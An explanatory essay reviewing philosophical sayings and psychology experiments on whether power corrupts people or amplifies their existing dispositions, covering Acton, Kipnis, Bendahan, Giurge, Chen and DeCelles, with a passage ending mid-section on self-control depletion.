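# Whether power corrupts people or amplifies the dispositions they already have

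## What it means to say that power corrupts or amplifies

Philosophers and historians have long asked whether power corrupts people, and psychologists have run experiments on the question since at least the early 1970s. The main alternative to the view that power makes people worse is that it brings out whatever character they already had.

Lord Acton, an English Catholic historian, wrote in a letter of 5 April 1887, part of the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He was arguing with Mandell Creighton, a fellow historian and an Anglican clergyman, about how to judge popes and kings. Creighton, as Acton understood him, wanted historians to start by presuming that such people had done no wrong. Acton thought that any presumption should run against holders of power, and should grow as their power grew. In his next sentence,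 which is less well known, he wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that authority adds further corruption. Acton therefore held one view about the kind of people who become great and another about what authority does to them, and the famous sentence expresses only the second.

The other saying, "if you want to test a man's character, give him power", is usually attributed to Abraham Lincoln, but he did not say it. Snopes, in *Did Lincoln Say, ‘If You Want to Test a Man’s Character, Give Him Power’?* (2019), traced it to the orator Robert Ingersoll, who said something close to it *about* Lincoln in a speech in Washington on 16 January 1883. Damron (2019), in *Did Lincoln Say, ‘To Test A Man’s Character, Give Him Power’?*, points out that a biography of Lincoln by Horatio Alger from the same year quotes nearly the same words from an unnamed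 speaker. The earliest false attribution that Snopes found dates from the early 1930s. People who study power still repeat the mistake. For example, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality*, opens by attributing the line to Lincoln.

The sayings lead to different predictions about what happens when a kind person and an unkind one are each put in charge of other people. If Acton is right, both will tend to behave worse than before. If Ingersoll is right, the difference between them will grow, because each now has room to act on their own disposition. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, a review of the psychological research, contrasts the same two views, but her version of Acton's sentence omits the words "tends to", which matter a little because a tendency allows exceptions.

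Psychologists have added two further positions. The first is that power strengthens whatever comes easily to the holder's mind, either from habit or because of something the holder has just seen or read (psychologists call this ease accessibility). The second is that power's effect depends on the role itself, specifically on whether the holder understands power mainly as responsibility for others or as an opportunity to pursue goals, whether the power seems fairly obtained and deserved, and whether the holder expects to keep it.

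### Power, disposition and change

Power here means having more control over outcomes that other people care about than they have over one's own outcomes. A manager who sets a worker's pay has power over the worker. Two traders who can each walk away from a deal have little power over each other.

Researchers define power in many ways, and Sturm and Antonakis (2015) list 23 definitions in *Interpersonal Power*. The sociologist Max Weber stressed the ability to carry out one's will. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) emphasized the capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. Sturm and Antonakis find control over resources too narrow, since a charismatic leader can influence people without controlling anything they need. They define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. The choice of definition makes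 little difference for most experiments, which give participants control over somebody's money, work or evaluation. But including discretion is useful, because a person with no freedom to choose what to do has little chance to show their character.

Status, the respect a person has from others, is distinct from power. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which status was associated with treating others more fairly and power with treating them less fairly. A study that mixes the two could therefore produce either result.

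A disposition is a lasting tendency to act, judge or feel in a certain way. Researchers measure it before giving anyone power. Three dispositions recur in this literature. People with a communal orientation tend to give to others according to their needs, without expecting a return, while people with an exchange orientation expect something comparable back. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image.

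A change of disposition is a change in a person's tendencies that would persist after the power is gone. A supervisor who snaps at her staff while she has the job, but is as patient as ever once she leaves it, has behaved differently for a while without changing her disposition.

The corruption claim is that power makes people more selfish or less ethical, whatever they were like before. "Corruption" here covers much more than taking bribes. The amplification claim is that power makes people act more in line with their existing dispositions, good or bad.

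### How experimenters give people power

Comparing people in office with everyone else will not settle whether power corrupts or amplifies, because people do not end up in office at random. Plato worried that power most easily corrupts those who seek it for its own sake. If grasping people work harder to get promoted, managers will be more grasping than their staff even if the job has no effect on anyone. This process, by which certain kinds of people seek, obtain or keep power, is called selection. Experimenters avoid it by assigning power at random.

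Some researchers give participants power by assigning roles. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From Power to Action*, had 32 students and university staff fill in a "Leadership Questionnaire" and told them that their answers would determine who managed a Lego building task. The experimenters had actually drawn the roles at random beforehand. The manager was to direct the builders, evaluate them in private and decide how to split a $15 bonus with them. On a scale from 0 to 6, managers rated their power at 5.21 on average and subordinates rated theirs at 1.43. The experimenter then announced that time had run out, so no manager directed any builders. Other researchers give participants a share in a decision. Fiske and Dépret, in a study that Guinote describes, told one group that their judgements of internship applicants would count for 30 per cent of the final decision and another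 group that theirs would count for nothing.

Control over money is a more direct form of power. In the dictator game, an economics experiment, a randomly chosen player decides how to split a sum with a second player, who has no say. Experimenters can raise or lower the first player's power by changing how many people the decision affects or which splits are possible.

The simplest methods give participants no actual power. In the recall task, participants write about an incident in which they controlled whether somebody else got something that person wanted, or were in a position to evaluate that person. In power priming, the experimenter evokes the idea of power more subtly. In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2008) gave participants 15 word fragments to complete, five of which could only become words such as "authority", "boss" or "executive".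 Other researchers have seated people in a high-status person's chair.

Sturm and Antonakis distrust the recall task because people who have just written about being in charge can guess what the study is about, and may then behave as they think powerful people behave. Psychologists call this a demand effect. People in the comparison group, who wrote about what they did yesterday, have no similar cue, so a difference between the groups might come from power or from guessing. The problem is especially serious on this topic because many participants will have heard that power corrupts. Word puzzles hide the purpose better, and when real money is involved, a selfish choice costs somebody money. Guinote is less concerned, and writes that the various methods generally have similar effects. Sturm and Antonakis had already argued that even if recalled power and real power produced similar results,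 the recall results could still be artefacts.

### One equation for both claims

Suppose an experimenter measures how caring each person is, gives power to half of them by lot, and then counts how many tokens each person gives away to a stranger. A simple model of the result is

B = b0 + b1P + b2D + b3(P×D)

B is generosity, in tokens given away. P is power, 1 for people who have it and 0 for people who do not. D is the disposition, +1 for a caring person and −1 for a selfish one. The four b's are numbers that the researcher estimates from the data:

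- b0 is what people give without power, averaged over the two types.
- b1 is the effect of power averaged over the two types. The corruption claim predicts that it is negative.
- b2 is how far the disposition shifts giving, up or down, when nobody has power.
- b3 is the trait-by-power interaction, the extent to which the effect of power differs with the person's disposition. The amplification claim predicts that it is positive.

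Suppose that without power the caring person gives 5 tokens and the selfish person gives 3, so b0 = 4 and b2 = 1. With power, the caring person gives 5 + b1 + b3 and the selfish person gives 3 + b1 − b3.

| Case | b1 | b3 | Caring person gives | Selfish person gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power | – | – | 5 | 3 |
| Power, pure amplification | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Power, pure corruption | −2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
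| Power, mixture | −1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If power only amplifies dispositions, the average stays at 4 and the gap between the two people doubles from 2 tokens to 4. If it only corrupts, both people become meaner by the same amount, so the gap stays at 2.

In the mixture row, average giving falls from 4 to 3, so the corruption claim is true of the group as a whole. The gap doubles, so the amplification claim is also true. Two researchers who ran this experiment could each report only one of these changes and believe they had refuted each other. The caring person still gives 5 tokens. Amplification alone would have made her more generous, but a general shift towards selfishness cancels that effect.

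To show that power makes good people better, b1 + b3 has to be above zero, which means comparing caring people who have power with caring people who do not. A positive b3 is not enough, because with b1 = −2 and b3 = 1, power would still lower the caring person from 5 tokens to 4.

Who is in the sample matters too. If three people in four are selfish, pure amplification lowers average giving from 3.5 tokens to 3, even though b1 is zero. An office that mostly attracts selfish people would therefore look as if it corrupted its holders when all it did was give them room. (Acton's remark that great men are mostly bad anyway would fit that case rather well.)

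Acton also held that more power corrupts more, but the model cannot represent degrees of power because P is either 0 or 1. It also has no term for anything in the holder's mind other than the lasting trait.

### Revealing a disposition and changing one

The coefficients describe a pattern of behavior but do not show what caused it, including whether power revealed a disposition or altered one.

The selfish person in the amplification row gives 3 tokens without power and 2 with it. Perhaps she always preferred to give 2, but gave 3 because she was afraid of what people would think, and power removed that fear. Or perhaps having power over other people taught her to care less about them, and she will go on caring less. Both explanations fit the token counts. The corruption row has the same ambiguity. If everybody gives two fewer tokens, power may have made everybody more selfish, or it may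 have exposed a selfishness that everybody had been hiding. In the second case, the pattern would be the one Acton described, but power would have produced it by revealing people's dispositions, as Ingersoll described.

The field's vocabulary can blur the distinction between corrupting and amplifying. Sturm and Antonakis write that the experience of power "changes individuals" by "activating individuals' underlying traits", which is not a change of disposition in the terms used here. They attribute this effect to power creating a "weak" situation, one that leaves people free to act on their own attitudes, so that differences between people predict behaviour better. Galinsky and colleagues made a similar argument in 2008, and most of their experiments are about powerful people following their own inclinations. In their fifth experiment, however, they asked participants to argue for a position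 they did not hold. The powerful participants felt that they had more choice, so they felt the inconsistency more sharply and shifted their attitudes to reduce it. An attitude on one issue is much narrower than a disposition, but the result is a reason not to assume that power only ever releases what was already there.

Experimenters usually measure each person's trait once and conduct once, and they compare people who have power with different people who don't. To tell whether power reveals a disposition or changes it, a researcher has to measure the same person before she gains power, while she has it and after she loses it. If the selfish person gives 3 tokens, then 2, then 3 again, her disposition has survived. If she gives 3, then 2, and still gives 2 long after she has lost power and everything that had held her back is in place again, something in her has changed.

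Even then, the researcher needs a comparison group of similar people who never had power, since people change over the years anyway. Losing power can also affect behavior; a former manager may be stingy out of resentment. (Sturm and Antonakis list how people cope with the loss as an open question.) Above all, the power has to last, because a disposition has hardly any time to change in a role that ends with the laboratory session. A one-session experiment that finds no lasting change therefore does not show that years in office would leave a person as they were.

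### How "power reveals character" can become unfalsifiable

If a minister takes bribes, his biographer might write that power revealed his greed, but if he had refused them, she would have written that it revealed his honesty. Nothing he did could count against her theory, because she infers his character from the same conduct she uses it to explain. Ingersoll argues the same way in his speech when he cites Lincoln's mercy in power as evidence that Lincoln was merciful at heart.

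Sturm and Antonakis object to the same mistake in definitions of power as influence. They argue that influence is an effect of power, and a researcher who defines a cause by its effects will always find the two together.

The claim that power amplifies a disposition D can be tested if researchers name D, measure it and predict how it will affect conduct before they give anyone power. The claim has sometimes failed such tests. In one experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, participants wrote down charities they liked and a week later chose which to support. With a blank screen, people in a powerful role were more likely to pick their favourites. When they had a list of charities to choose from, they picked others, whereas people without power did not shift in this way.

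A milder form of the same circularity arises when a researcher measures a dozen traits and reports the one that happened to predict conduct, because the researcher has then used the outcome to choose the trait. Guinote's proposal that power magnifies whichever traits, states or desires are active in a given situation carries the same risk. If the researcher may decide afterwards what was active, every possible result fits. An experimenter avoids the problem by planting a cue in advance to activate a particular trait, state or desire.

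Defenders of the corruption claim can also explain away any decent ruler, either as one of the exceptions that "tends to" allows or as someone who never had enough power for the effect to show. Examples of individual rulers therefore won't settle the argument, but a lottery might, if it put some people in charge and left others without power, with equal numbers of caring and selfish people in each group. If the people in charge turned out on average to be no less generous than the rest, b1 would not be negative for that kind and amount of power.

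## The case that power changes people for the worse

The claim that power corrupts is most persuasive when it comes with an explanation of how power could make a decent person worse. The psychologist David Kipnis gave one. In his account, a supervisor who wants her staff to work faster has to persuade them if she has no say over their pay or jobs. If she can give raises, dock wages or transfer people, she has quicker means, and having them leads her to use them. When output rises, she credits her own orders and incentives. She then respects her staff less, because they seem to work only when someone makes them. Finally, she loses interest in their company. None of these steps requires her to be greedy or cruel, so if Kipnis is right, the same thing can happen to a kind supervisor.

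Kipnis tested this in a 1972 experiment, published as "Does Power Corrupt?". He had 28 business students supervise workers remotely in a simulated job. Half could use powers such as raises and transfers, and the other half could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, an undergraduate thesis by MacLellan (2013), summarises Kipnis's results. The supervisors with powers made 198 attempts to influence the workers and relied on persuasion in only 32, or 16 per cent. They also rated the workers lower than the other supervisors did. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute the workers' effort to their own motivation, whereas those with powers tended to credit external causes such as pay. When Kipnis asked the supervisors whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, 79 per cent of those without powers were interested,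 compared with 35 per cent of those with them.

These results match Kipnis's account, but some of them have innocent explanations. Supervisors without powers could only use persuasion, so they were bound to rely on it more, and offering someone a raise is hardly selfish. A supervisor who offered a raise also had good reason to think that the money helped. The low ratings and the lack of interest in a coffee are better evidence, although the groups were small. Of the 14 supervisors in each group, 5 with powers were interested in a coffee, compared with 11 without. Kipnis also found that supervisors with powers thought less of a worker the more often they had tried to influence him, but perhaps they tried more often with workers they already thought poor. He found no difference in self-esteem between the two groups of supervisors.

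MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's study, even after asking specialists, so he tried one with seven students, too few to settle the matter. He reports that they used their powers in only 2 of 28 attempts, and suggests that managers now find the blatant use of power less acceptable. But he seems to have counted only threats. Every student who had the power to offer a raise offered one, which Kipnis would have counted as a use of power.

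Foulk ran a larger experiment in real workplaces, with 108 managers over ten workdays. On half of the days, the managers did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful, and Foulk compared how they treated other people on days with and without the exercise. The results largely fit Acton's prediction that power makes people behave worse. Because the experiment compared the same managers on different days, the results can't be explained by what kind of people become managers. However, the exercise didn't change how much power the managers actually had.

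### Why power might loosen anyone's restraint

In 2003, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed a more general mechanism, the approach-inhibition theory. As Guinote summarises it, people with power encounter rewards and opportunities, which activate a motivational system that draws their attention to rewards, lifts their mood and loosens their inhibitions. People without power face threats and punishment, which activate a different system that makes them vigilant and inhibits their behaviour. People who gain power should therefore notice possible rewards sooner and be less likely to stop themselves from taking them.

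Loosened inhibitions do not make a person selfish by themselves, since an uninhibited person might give her money away. The argument that they corrupt people has to assume that most people have selfish impulses which they normally hold back. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, Van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption openly. It argues that everybody has self-interest as a goal and that power makes people more effective at pursuing their goals. This version of the corruption claim resembles the amplification view, because power strengthens a motive that was already there, but it implies that power makes everybody worse because everybody has that motive.

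Some of the earlier experiments that Giurge and colleagues review fit this only partly. Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky found that power made people behave less ethically, for example by lying, when they stood to benefit, but more ethically when someone else did. Handgraaf and colleagues found that people with more power in a dictator game were more self-interested, but that the effect shrank when the other player was entirely powerless, which fits poorly with Acton's claim that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

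Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, put the idea of weakened restraint into a formula. A leader chooses how much, x, to take at his followers' expense. In slightly simplified notation, his satisfaction is

U = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

In one model, a person gains a fixed amount from each unit he takes. He feels guilty about each unit beyond what the people around him would accept, but less so as his power grows. He stops at that limit if the guilt per unit is greater than the gain, and takes as much as he can if it is less.

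Suppose that each unit brings a leader 5 points and that gaining power lowers c by 3. A leader whose c was 7 used to stop at n, but now his c is 4 and he takes everything available. Another leader's c falls from 12 to 9, and he still stops at n. Power has weakened both men's restraint by the same amount, but only one of them behaves any worse. An experimenter who sees only their choices would think that power corrupts some kinds of people and spares others. (Bendahan and colleagues assume that c falls with power, on the strength of earlier research. They did not measure it.)

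### Leaders with real followers and real money

In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues put 162 business students in Switzerland in charge of the pay of either one or three other students in the same room. By default the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, and 100 points were worth $5.60. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and cost the followers 180. Each leader made one anonymous choice, and none knew that the number of followers and options varied between leaders.

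More followers meant more power over people, and more options meant more discretion. Giurge and colleagues used the same design with business students, whom they paid in euros. They assigned 177 students to be leaders and excluded 28, mostly because their sessions were too small to keep choices anonymous or because they had filled in a test carelessly. The table shows how many leaders took a selfish option in each experiment. The upper row is estimated from a statistical model, and the lower row is based on a count of the choices.

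| Leaders who chose selfishly | One follower, no extra option | Three followers, no extra option | One follower, extra option | Three followers, extra option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendahan and colleagues | 39% | 61% | 59% | 78% |
| Giurge and colleagues | 24% | 26% | 53% | 47% |

Leaders with the extra option were more selfish in both experiments, but some of that increase requires no change in the leader. Someone choosing at random would pick a selfish option a third of the time from the shorter list and half the time from the longer one. A student who would not choose selfishly for 50 points ($2.80) might do so for 150 ($8.40) without any change in her values.

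Extra followers made leaders more selfish only in the Swiss experiment. When a leader there took 50 points from one follower, that person lost 60, whereas a leader with three followers made each of them lose only 20 and so may have felt less harmful. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem when discussing their second experiment, which had the same feature. They compare it to politicians raiding public funds, where each taxpayer loses very little.

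### How leaders reasoned about other people's dilemmas

Giurge and colleagues added a test of moral reasoning, which leaders took after learning how many followers and options they had but before deciding on the payouts. They read three dilemmas: whether students should occupy a university building to protest against a war, whether to hire a member of a minority in a prejudiced community, and whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. For each, they said what should be done, rated the importance of 12 considerations and ranked the top four.

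The test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which holds that people first reason from reward and punishment, then from the approval of others and the law, and at the most advanced stages from justice and the good of everyone. The score is a percentage that shows how much weight a person gives to these last, principled considerations.

Leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The average score was 39. The number of options had no clear effect on scores.

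The dilemmas are harder for defenders of the amplification claim to explain than the selfish payouts. They can say that a leader who took a selfish payout always wanted the money and that power let him take it. But a leader with three followers had nothing to gain from his opinion of the doctor, and he was no freer to express it than a leader with one. Giurge and colleagues assigned the followers at random, so the two groups should have had the same dispositions on average. If power only gives people room to act on the values they already have, both groups should have reasoned about the doctor in the same way.

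Defenders of the view that power amplifies existing dispositions could reply that people with less power pretend to be principled, while people with more power don't bother. The test partly guards against this because it includes impressive-sounding nonsense, and Giurge and colleagues excluded 11 leaders who had rated the nonsense as important. A better reply is that power strengthened each leader's own way of reasoning, and that most of these students already leaned towards less principled reasoning. If so, the most principled students should have become more principled. Checking this would require each leader's score from before he had power, which the researchers did not collect.

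For the same reason, the "decrease" in principled reasoning is a difference between two groups of people. It appeared within a single session, so nobody knows whether it would last after the power ended. Among the 51 leaders whose session size the researchers recorded, those with three followers tended to be in larger sessions, and a fuller room might have affected them in ways unrelated to power.

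Leaders who reasoned in a less principled way tended to choose more selfish payouts, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). Extra followers changed leaders' reasoning but had no clear effect on their payouts, and the reverse was true of extra options. Giurge and colleagues found an indirect path from followers through reasoning to selfishness, which they call suggestive. However, they built the model after seeing the data, and the path was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for age, gender, education and work.

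### Whether honesty protected leaders

Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to observing the same people before and after they gain power. Several weeks before the game, the researchers gave the students a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty, and took saliva samples to measure testosterone. On the day of the game, they asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and the researchers announced this result before play began, so every leader knew what the others thought was right.

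The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. They all began with one follower and three options. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, received two more followers for the second stage and a fourth, very selfish option for the third, while the other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

Power had an effect across the whole group. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47 per cent of those whose power stayed the same never took a selfish option in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 per cent for leaders who gained power, and stayed between 13 and 15 per cent for the rest. Most of the rise came with the fourth option. The smaller rise after leaders gained followers fell just short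 of statistical significance, so much of the overall effect may again be due to the larger temptation.

Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices to begin with, but when they gained power, their selfishness grew about as much as everybody else's. In the equation, honesty (b2) and power (b1) each had a clear effect, but Bendahan and colleagues found no interaction between them (b3). The interaction estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, the effect of power could be up to about 30 per cent smaller for a leader one standard deviation more honest than average.

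Power made leaders more selfish whether their testosterone was high or low, but the effect was more than twice as large when it was high. Men had over five times as much testosterone as women on average, so this is partly a comparison between men and women, although the researchers controlled for sex. The result fits the mixed pattern, in which power makes everybody worse but some people more so. It does not clearly show power bringing out existing character, because testosterone did not clearly predict how selfish leaders were before any of them gained power. Mead (2018) followed up on the result and proposed that power increases narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement, and does so most in people with high testosterone. Kipnis had also linked power to entitlement.

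Bendahan and colleagues conclude that even honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives", but this goes beyond their evidence. They asked before the game what a responsible leader should do and did not ask again afterwards, so the leaders may have kept their opinion and ignored it.

### What an average decline can hide

Defenders of the amplification claim can answer that when most people in a sample are selfish, amplification alone can make average behavior worse even if some people behave better. This reply is somewhat plausible here because Kipnis, Bendahan and Giurge all recruited business students. MacLellan cites a 1973 study in which MBA students scored higher than managers on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people.

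Kipnis's results, as MacLellan reports them, are not broken down by type of person. Giurge and colleagues did not measure prior dispositions either, and they suggest repeating their experiment with people who are naturally concerned about others. Only Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment measured traits well enough to test the reply that power amplifies existing dispositions, and its result for honesty goes against that reply.

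Even that test could hardly detect anyone getting better, though it could detect some people getting worse faster than others. Bendahan and colleagues counted each decision as either selfish or not, and put the default and generous options together in the second category. A leader who switched from the default to the generous option when she gained power would have been recorded as unchanged. Honesty is also only one disposition, and others, such as moral identity, might matter more.

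The scale that Giurge and colleagues used is even less suitable for this purpose, because it ranks the generous option as more self-interested than the default. Their raw counts point weakly in the other direction, since 44 per cent of leaders with three followers chose the generous option, compared with 34 per cent of leaders with one. That difference could easily be chance. Generosity also benefited others more when leaders had three followers, since the same sacrifice of 10 points gave other people 60 points instead of 20.

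## The case that power brings out traits people already have

People who believe that power brings out existing traits argue that it makes people less dependent on others, and so freer to act on inclinations they already had. A junior employee who thinks her manager is a fool usually keeps it to herself, because he decides her pay and shifts. If she gets his job, she has less need to be careful. As Galinsky and colleagues point out, powerful people depend less on others than others depend on them, so they can satisfy their own needs and desires more easily. They also have less reason to fear disapproval or revenge.

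*Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (Nautilus, 2017) quotes a popular version of this view from Michelle Obama's speech at the 2012 Democratic convention: "Being president doesn't change who you are. It reveals who you are." She said that a president making a decision has only his values, vision and experience to guide him. Someone at the top has fewer instructions to follow than a junior employee, whose conduct reflects her instructions as much as her character.

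Both versions resemble the approach-inhibition theory, which also holds that power loosens restraint. The disagreement is about what people were restraining. If they mostly hold back selfish impulses, power will make selfish people worse but won't make kind people kinder. Power can make a kind person kinder only if something was holding her kindness back, such as a fear of getting hurt, of looking foolish or of interfering where she had no authority. Galinsky gave Live Science the example of a scream from a dark alley, where even a very good person might hesitate to run in and help.

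"Power brings out character" can describe two different results. Either good people get better and selfish people get worse, or selfish people get worse and good people stay as they were. The second result is much closer to Acton's view, because average behaviour still declines and nobody improves.

### Power, alcohol and anonymity

*Drunk, Powerful, and in the Dark* (Hirsh, Galinsky and Zhong, 2011) proposed that power loosens restraint in much the same way as alcohol and anonymity do. All three have a reputation for making people behave badly, but studies have also linked them to generous behaviour. Hirsh and colleagues wanted one mechanism that could explain both.

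In their model, a situation usually suggests several responses. A manager with a bonus to hand out might think of keeping most of it, sharing it equally or giving it to whoever worked hardest. The conflict between these ideas activates what psychologists call the behavioural inhibition system, which makes people hesitate. Power makes the competing ideas less noticeable, so the manager feels less conflict and acts without hesitating on whichever idea is most prominent in her mind. If that idea is to share the money, power makes her more likely to share it.

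According to Hirsh and colleagues, power, alcohol and anonymity each lower inhibition in a different way. Power makes people focus on goals and rewards. Alcohol uses up the mental capacity they need to consider several responses at once. Anonymity makes them worry less about what others will think. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Powerful, Intoxicated, Anonymous*, adds that someone affected by all three, such as a powerful man who enters an anonymous chat room after drinking all night, is likely to be the least inhibited of all.

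This account differs slightly from the simpler explanation based on dependence, in which powerful people stop worrying about what others think. Hirsh and colleagues attribute that effect mainly to anonymity. The distinction matters outside the laboratory because many powerful people are highly visible. A president may be very focused on her goals while millions of people watch what she does.

The model also allows that the most prominent response may come from a lasting disposition, in which case power reveals the person, or from something in the surroundings. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, a review of research on power and the reading of emotions, explains that strong outside cues can determine what powerful people do, and that dispositions come through when such cues are absent. Galinsky therefore said that disinhibition can "both reveal and shape the person". The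 amplification claim covers only part of what the model predicts.

Hirsh and colleagues based their account on earlier research and did not test it with a new experiment. Some of that research suggests that power makes people act more readily, whatever their character. Galinsky and colleagues found in 2003 that participants who had recalled having power were more likely to act in a social dilemma, where individual and group interests conflict, whether acting helped the group or hurt it. Because the researchers assigned the memories at random, the people who helped were not kinder on average than the people who did harm. To show that dispositions determine whether power leads people to help or harm, researchers have to measure those dispositions.

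### Givers and exchangers in the professor's chair

*Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, 2001) reports the best-known experiments on whether power brings out existing traits. The experiments compared people with a communal orientation ("communals"), who give according to need, with people with an exchange orientation ("exchangers"), who expect a comparable return.

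In the first study, some participants did a word-search puzzle with hidden words related to power, while others did one with neutral words. Each participant then divided some work between themselves and another person. Taking more of the work was the considerate choice because it left less for the other person.

The third study used the same task but replaced the puzzle with a real office. Some participants sat in a professor's chair, which put them in a position of power without anyone mentioning power.

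Chen and colleagues' second study also relied on cues in the surroundings. It included an equal-power group, so power could be compared with equality as well as with weakness. Without that group, a difference between bosses and subordinates could come entirely from the effect of weakness on subordinates. The overall pattern was the same in all three studies. When power was on their minds, communals responded in socially responsible ways, and exchangers responded more in line with their own interests. Chen and colleagues attribute both results to power, so on their account it made good people better and more selfish people worse.

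Chen and colleagues report that these effects were nonconscious, which would make demand effects less of a concern here than in the recall task.

### The goals that power calls to mind

These results are hard to explain if power works by removing dependence and fear. Every participant who divided the work controlled how much the other person would have to do, and neither the neutral puzzle nor the power puzzle changed that. Since participants in both groups were equally dependent on others, a change in dependence cannot explain why they behaved differently.

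Chen and colleagues' own theory explains this better than plain amplification does. They proposed that people associate power with different goals, so that communals think of being responsible for others while exchangers think of what they can get. On this account, the goals may be inactive until power brings them to mind, so communals need not be more giving beforehand. Power should push the two groups in opposite directions from wherever they start. Plain amplification requires communals to be at least slightly more giving already, because power can only enlarge a difference that exists.

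The two accounts differ on how well a person's everyday behaviour predicts what she will do once she has power. If power removes fear, she should already show some of the behaviour she will show as a boss, particularly when she is relaxed or unobserved. If power instead activates goals that she associates with it, her everyday behaviour may be a poor guide, and an observer would learn more by asking her what she thinks power is for.

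### Moral identity and the shared pool

DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, predicted that feeling powerful would make people with a weak moral identity more self-interested and people with a strong one less so. They reported this pattern in both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment.

*Why Power Corrupts*, in Smithsonian Magazine, describes how researchers asked 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates how important traits such as being caring, compassionate, fair and generous were to their sense of self. Some of the undergraduates wrote about a time they had felt powerful, while others wrote about an ordinary day. The researchers then told them that they shared a pool of 500 points with other people. Each student could take up to ten points, and each point improved their chance of winning $100 in a lottery. If the group took too many, the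 pool would run out and nobody would win anything, but the students didn't know how many was too many.

Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students who scored low on moral identity took about 7.5 points and those who scored high took about 5.5. Power therefore made low scorers about a point more selfish and high scorers about a point less selfish. Power also made good people behave better in Chen's experiment.

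Moral identity made no difference among students who had written about an ordinary day. If amplification means multiplying an existing difference, "release" describes the pattern better, because there was no difference to multiply. Perhaps everybody without power followed the same rough idea of a reasonable share, and feeling powerful freed people to take more or less than that, as they preferred. This pattern is also consistent with the fear account, which predicts hidden differences among people without power.

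The view that power brings out existing traits still needs to explain why students with a strong moral identity took as much as everyone else when they felt no power. They might have worried that others would take more if they took less. Someone who feels powerful may worry less about that, or may feel that her own restraint will make a difference.

Students also had a self-interested reason to hold back in this game, because everyone would have lost the chance of $100 if the pool had run out. A student who took 5.5 points might have been protecting her own chances along with everybody else's. Self-interest doesn't explain why power lowered the number of points taken only among students with a strong moral identity, but it makes the points a less pure measure of kindness than money given to a stranger.

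In the survey, the working adults said whether they had cheated their employer in the past week. Smithsonian Magazine reports that assertive people were more likely than passive people to say they had cheated if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one. The researchers did not assign anyone to feel powerful, so other differences between the groups could explain the results. People who care strongly about being moral may also be especially reluctant to admit to cheating, even to themselves.

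### Moral awareness as the missing link

DeCelles and colleagues also proposed moral awareness, roughly how much a person notices the moral side of a decision, as a reason for the crossover. They found that power increased moral awareness among people with a strong moral identity and decreased it among people with a weak one, and that this awareness in turn affected how self-interested people were. DeCelles told Smithsonian Magazine that the powerful students with a strong moral identity better understood how their actions would affect others, and that this was the crucial mechanism.

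This explanation has little to do with lost inhibitions. A person with low moral awareness doesn't think about the other people, whereas a disinhibited person knows that taking the points may hurt them and no longer holds back. If awareness changes, telling a powerful person how a decision will affect others could help, because she hasn't thought about it. It will do less good if only inhibition changes, because she already knows.

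The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the crossover. People who have decided to take little may describe the decision in more moral terms, so awareness and restraint can go together even if awareness doesn't cause restraint. A stronger test would be to make a randomly chosen group of participants more aware of the effects on others and see whether the difference between people with strong and weak moral identities disappeared.

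The results also need to be reconciled with those of Giurge and colleagues, who found that leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way on average. Noticing a moral issue and reasoning about it are different skills. Giurge's dilemmas made it clear that there was something to decide, so they hardly tested awareness in DeCelles's sense.

Bendahan's finding that power made honest leaders more selfish by about as much as it did other leaders is a more direct challenge. Honesty seems closely related to moral identity, so it might be expected to protect leaders too. The conflict may come partly from a difference between the experiments. Bendahan's leaders got real control over more people and then a larger temptation, while DeCelles's students had the same ten points available whether they had written about power or about an ordinary day. Her experiment shows what a feeling of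 power does when the temptation stays constant. A strong moral identity might prevent selfishness when people only feel powerful, but not when they also have more to gain.

Demand effects could also have produced the crossover. After writing about being powerful, students who saw themselves as moral might have acted as they thought a good leader should, while other students would have had no such image to live up to.

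### When self-control runs low

Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015), in *Out of Control!?*, studied moral identity and power together with a third factor, the tiredness that comes from exercising self-control. They relied on a theory that self-control is a limited resource, which people deplete by using it. Earlier studies had found that depletion made people with a weak moral identity more likely to behave antisocially, for example by cheating, but had no such effect on people with a strong one. Joosten and colleagues asked whether depletion would also make people with a weak moral identity, but not those with a strong one, less likely to help others.

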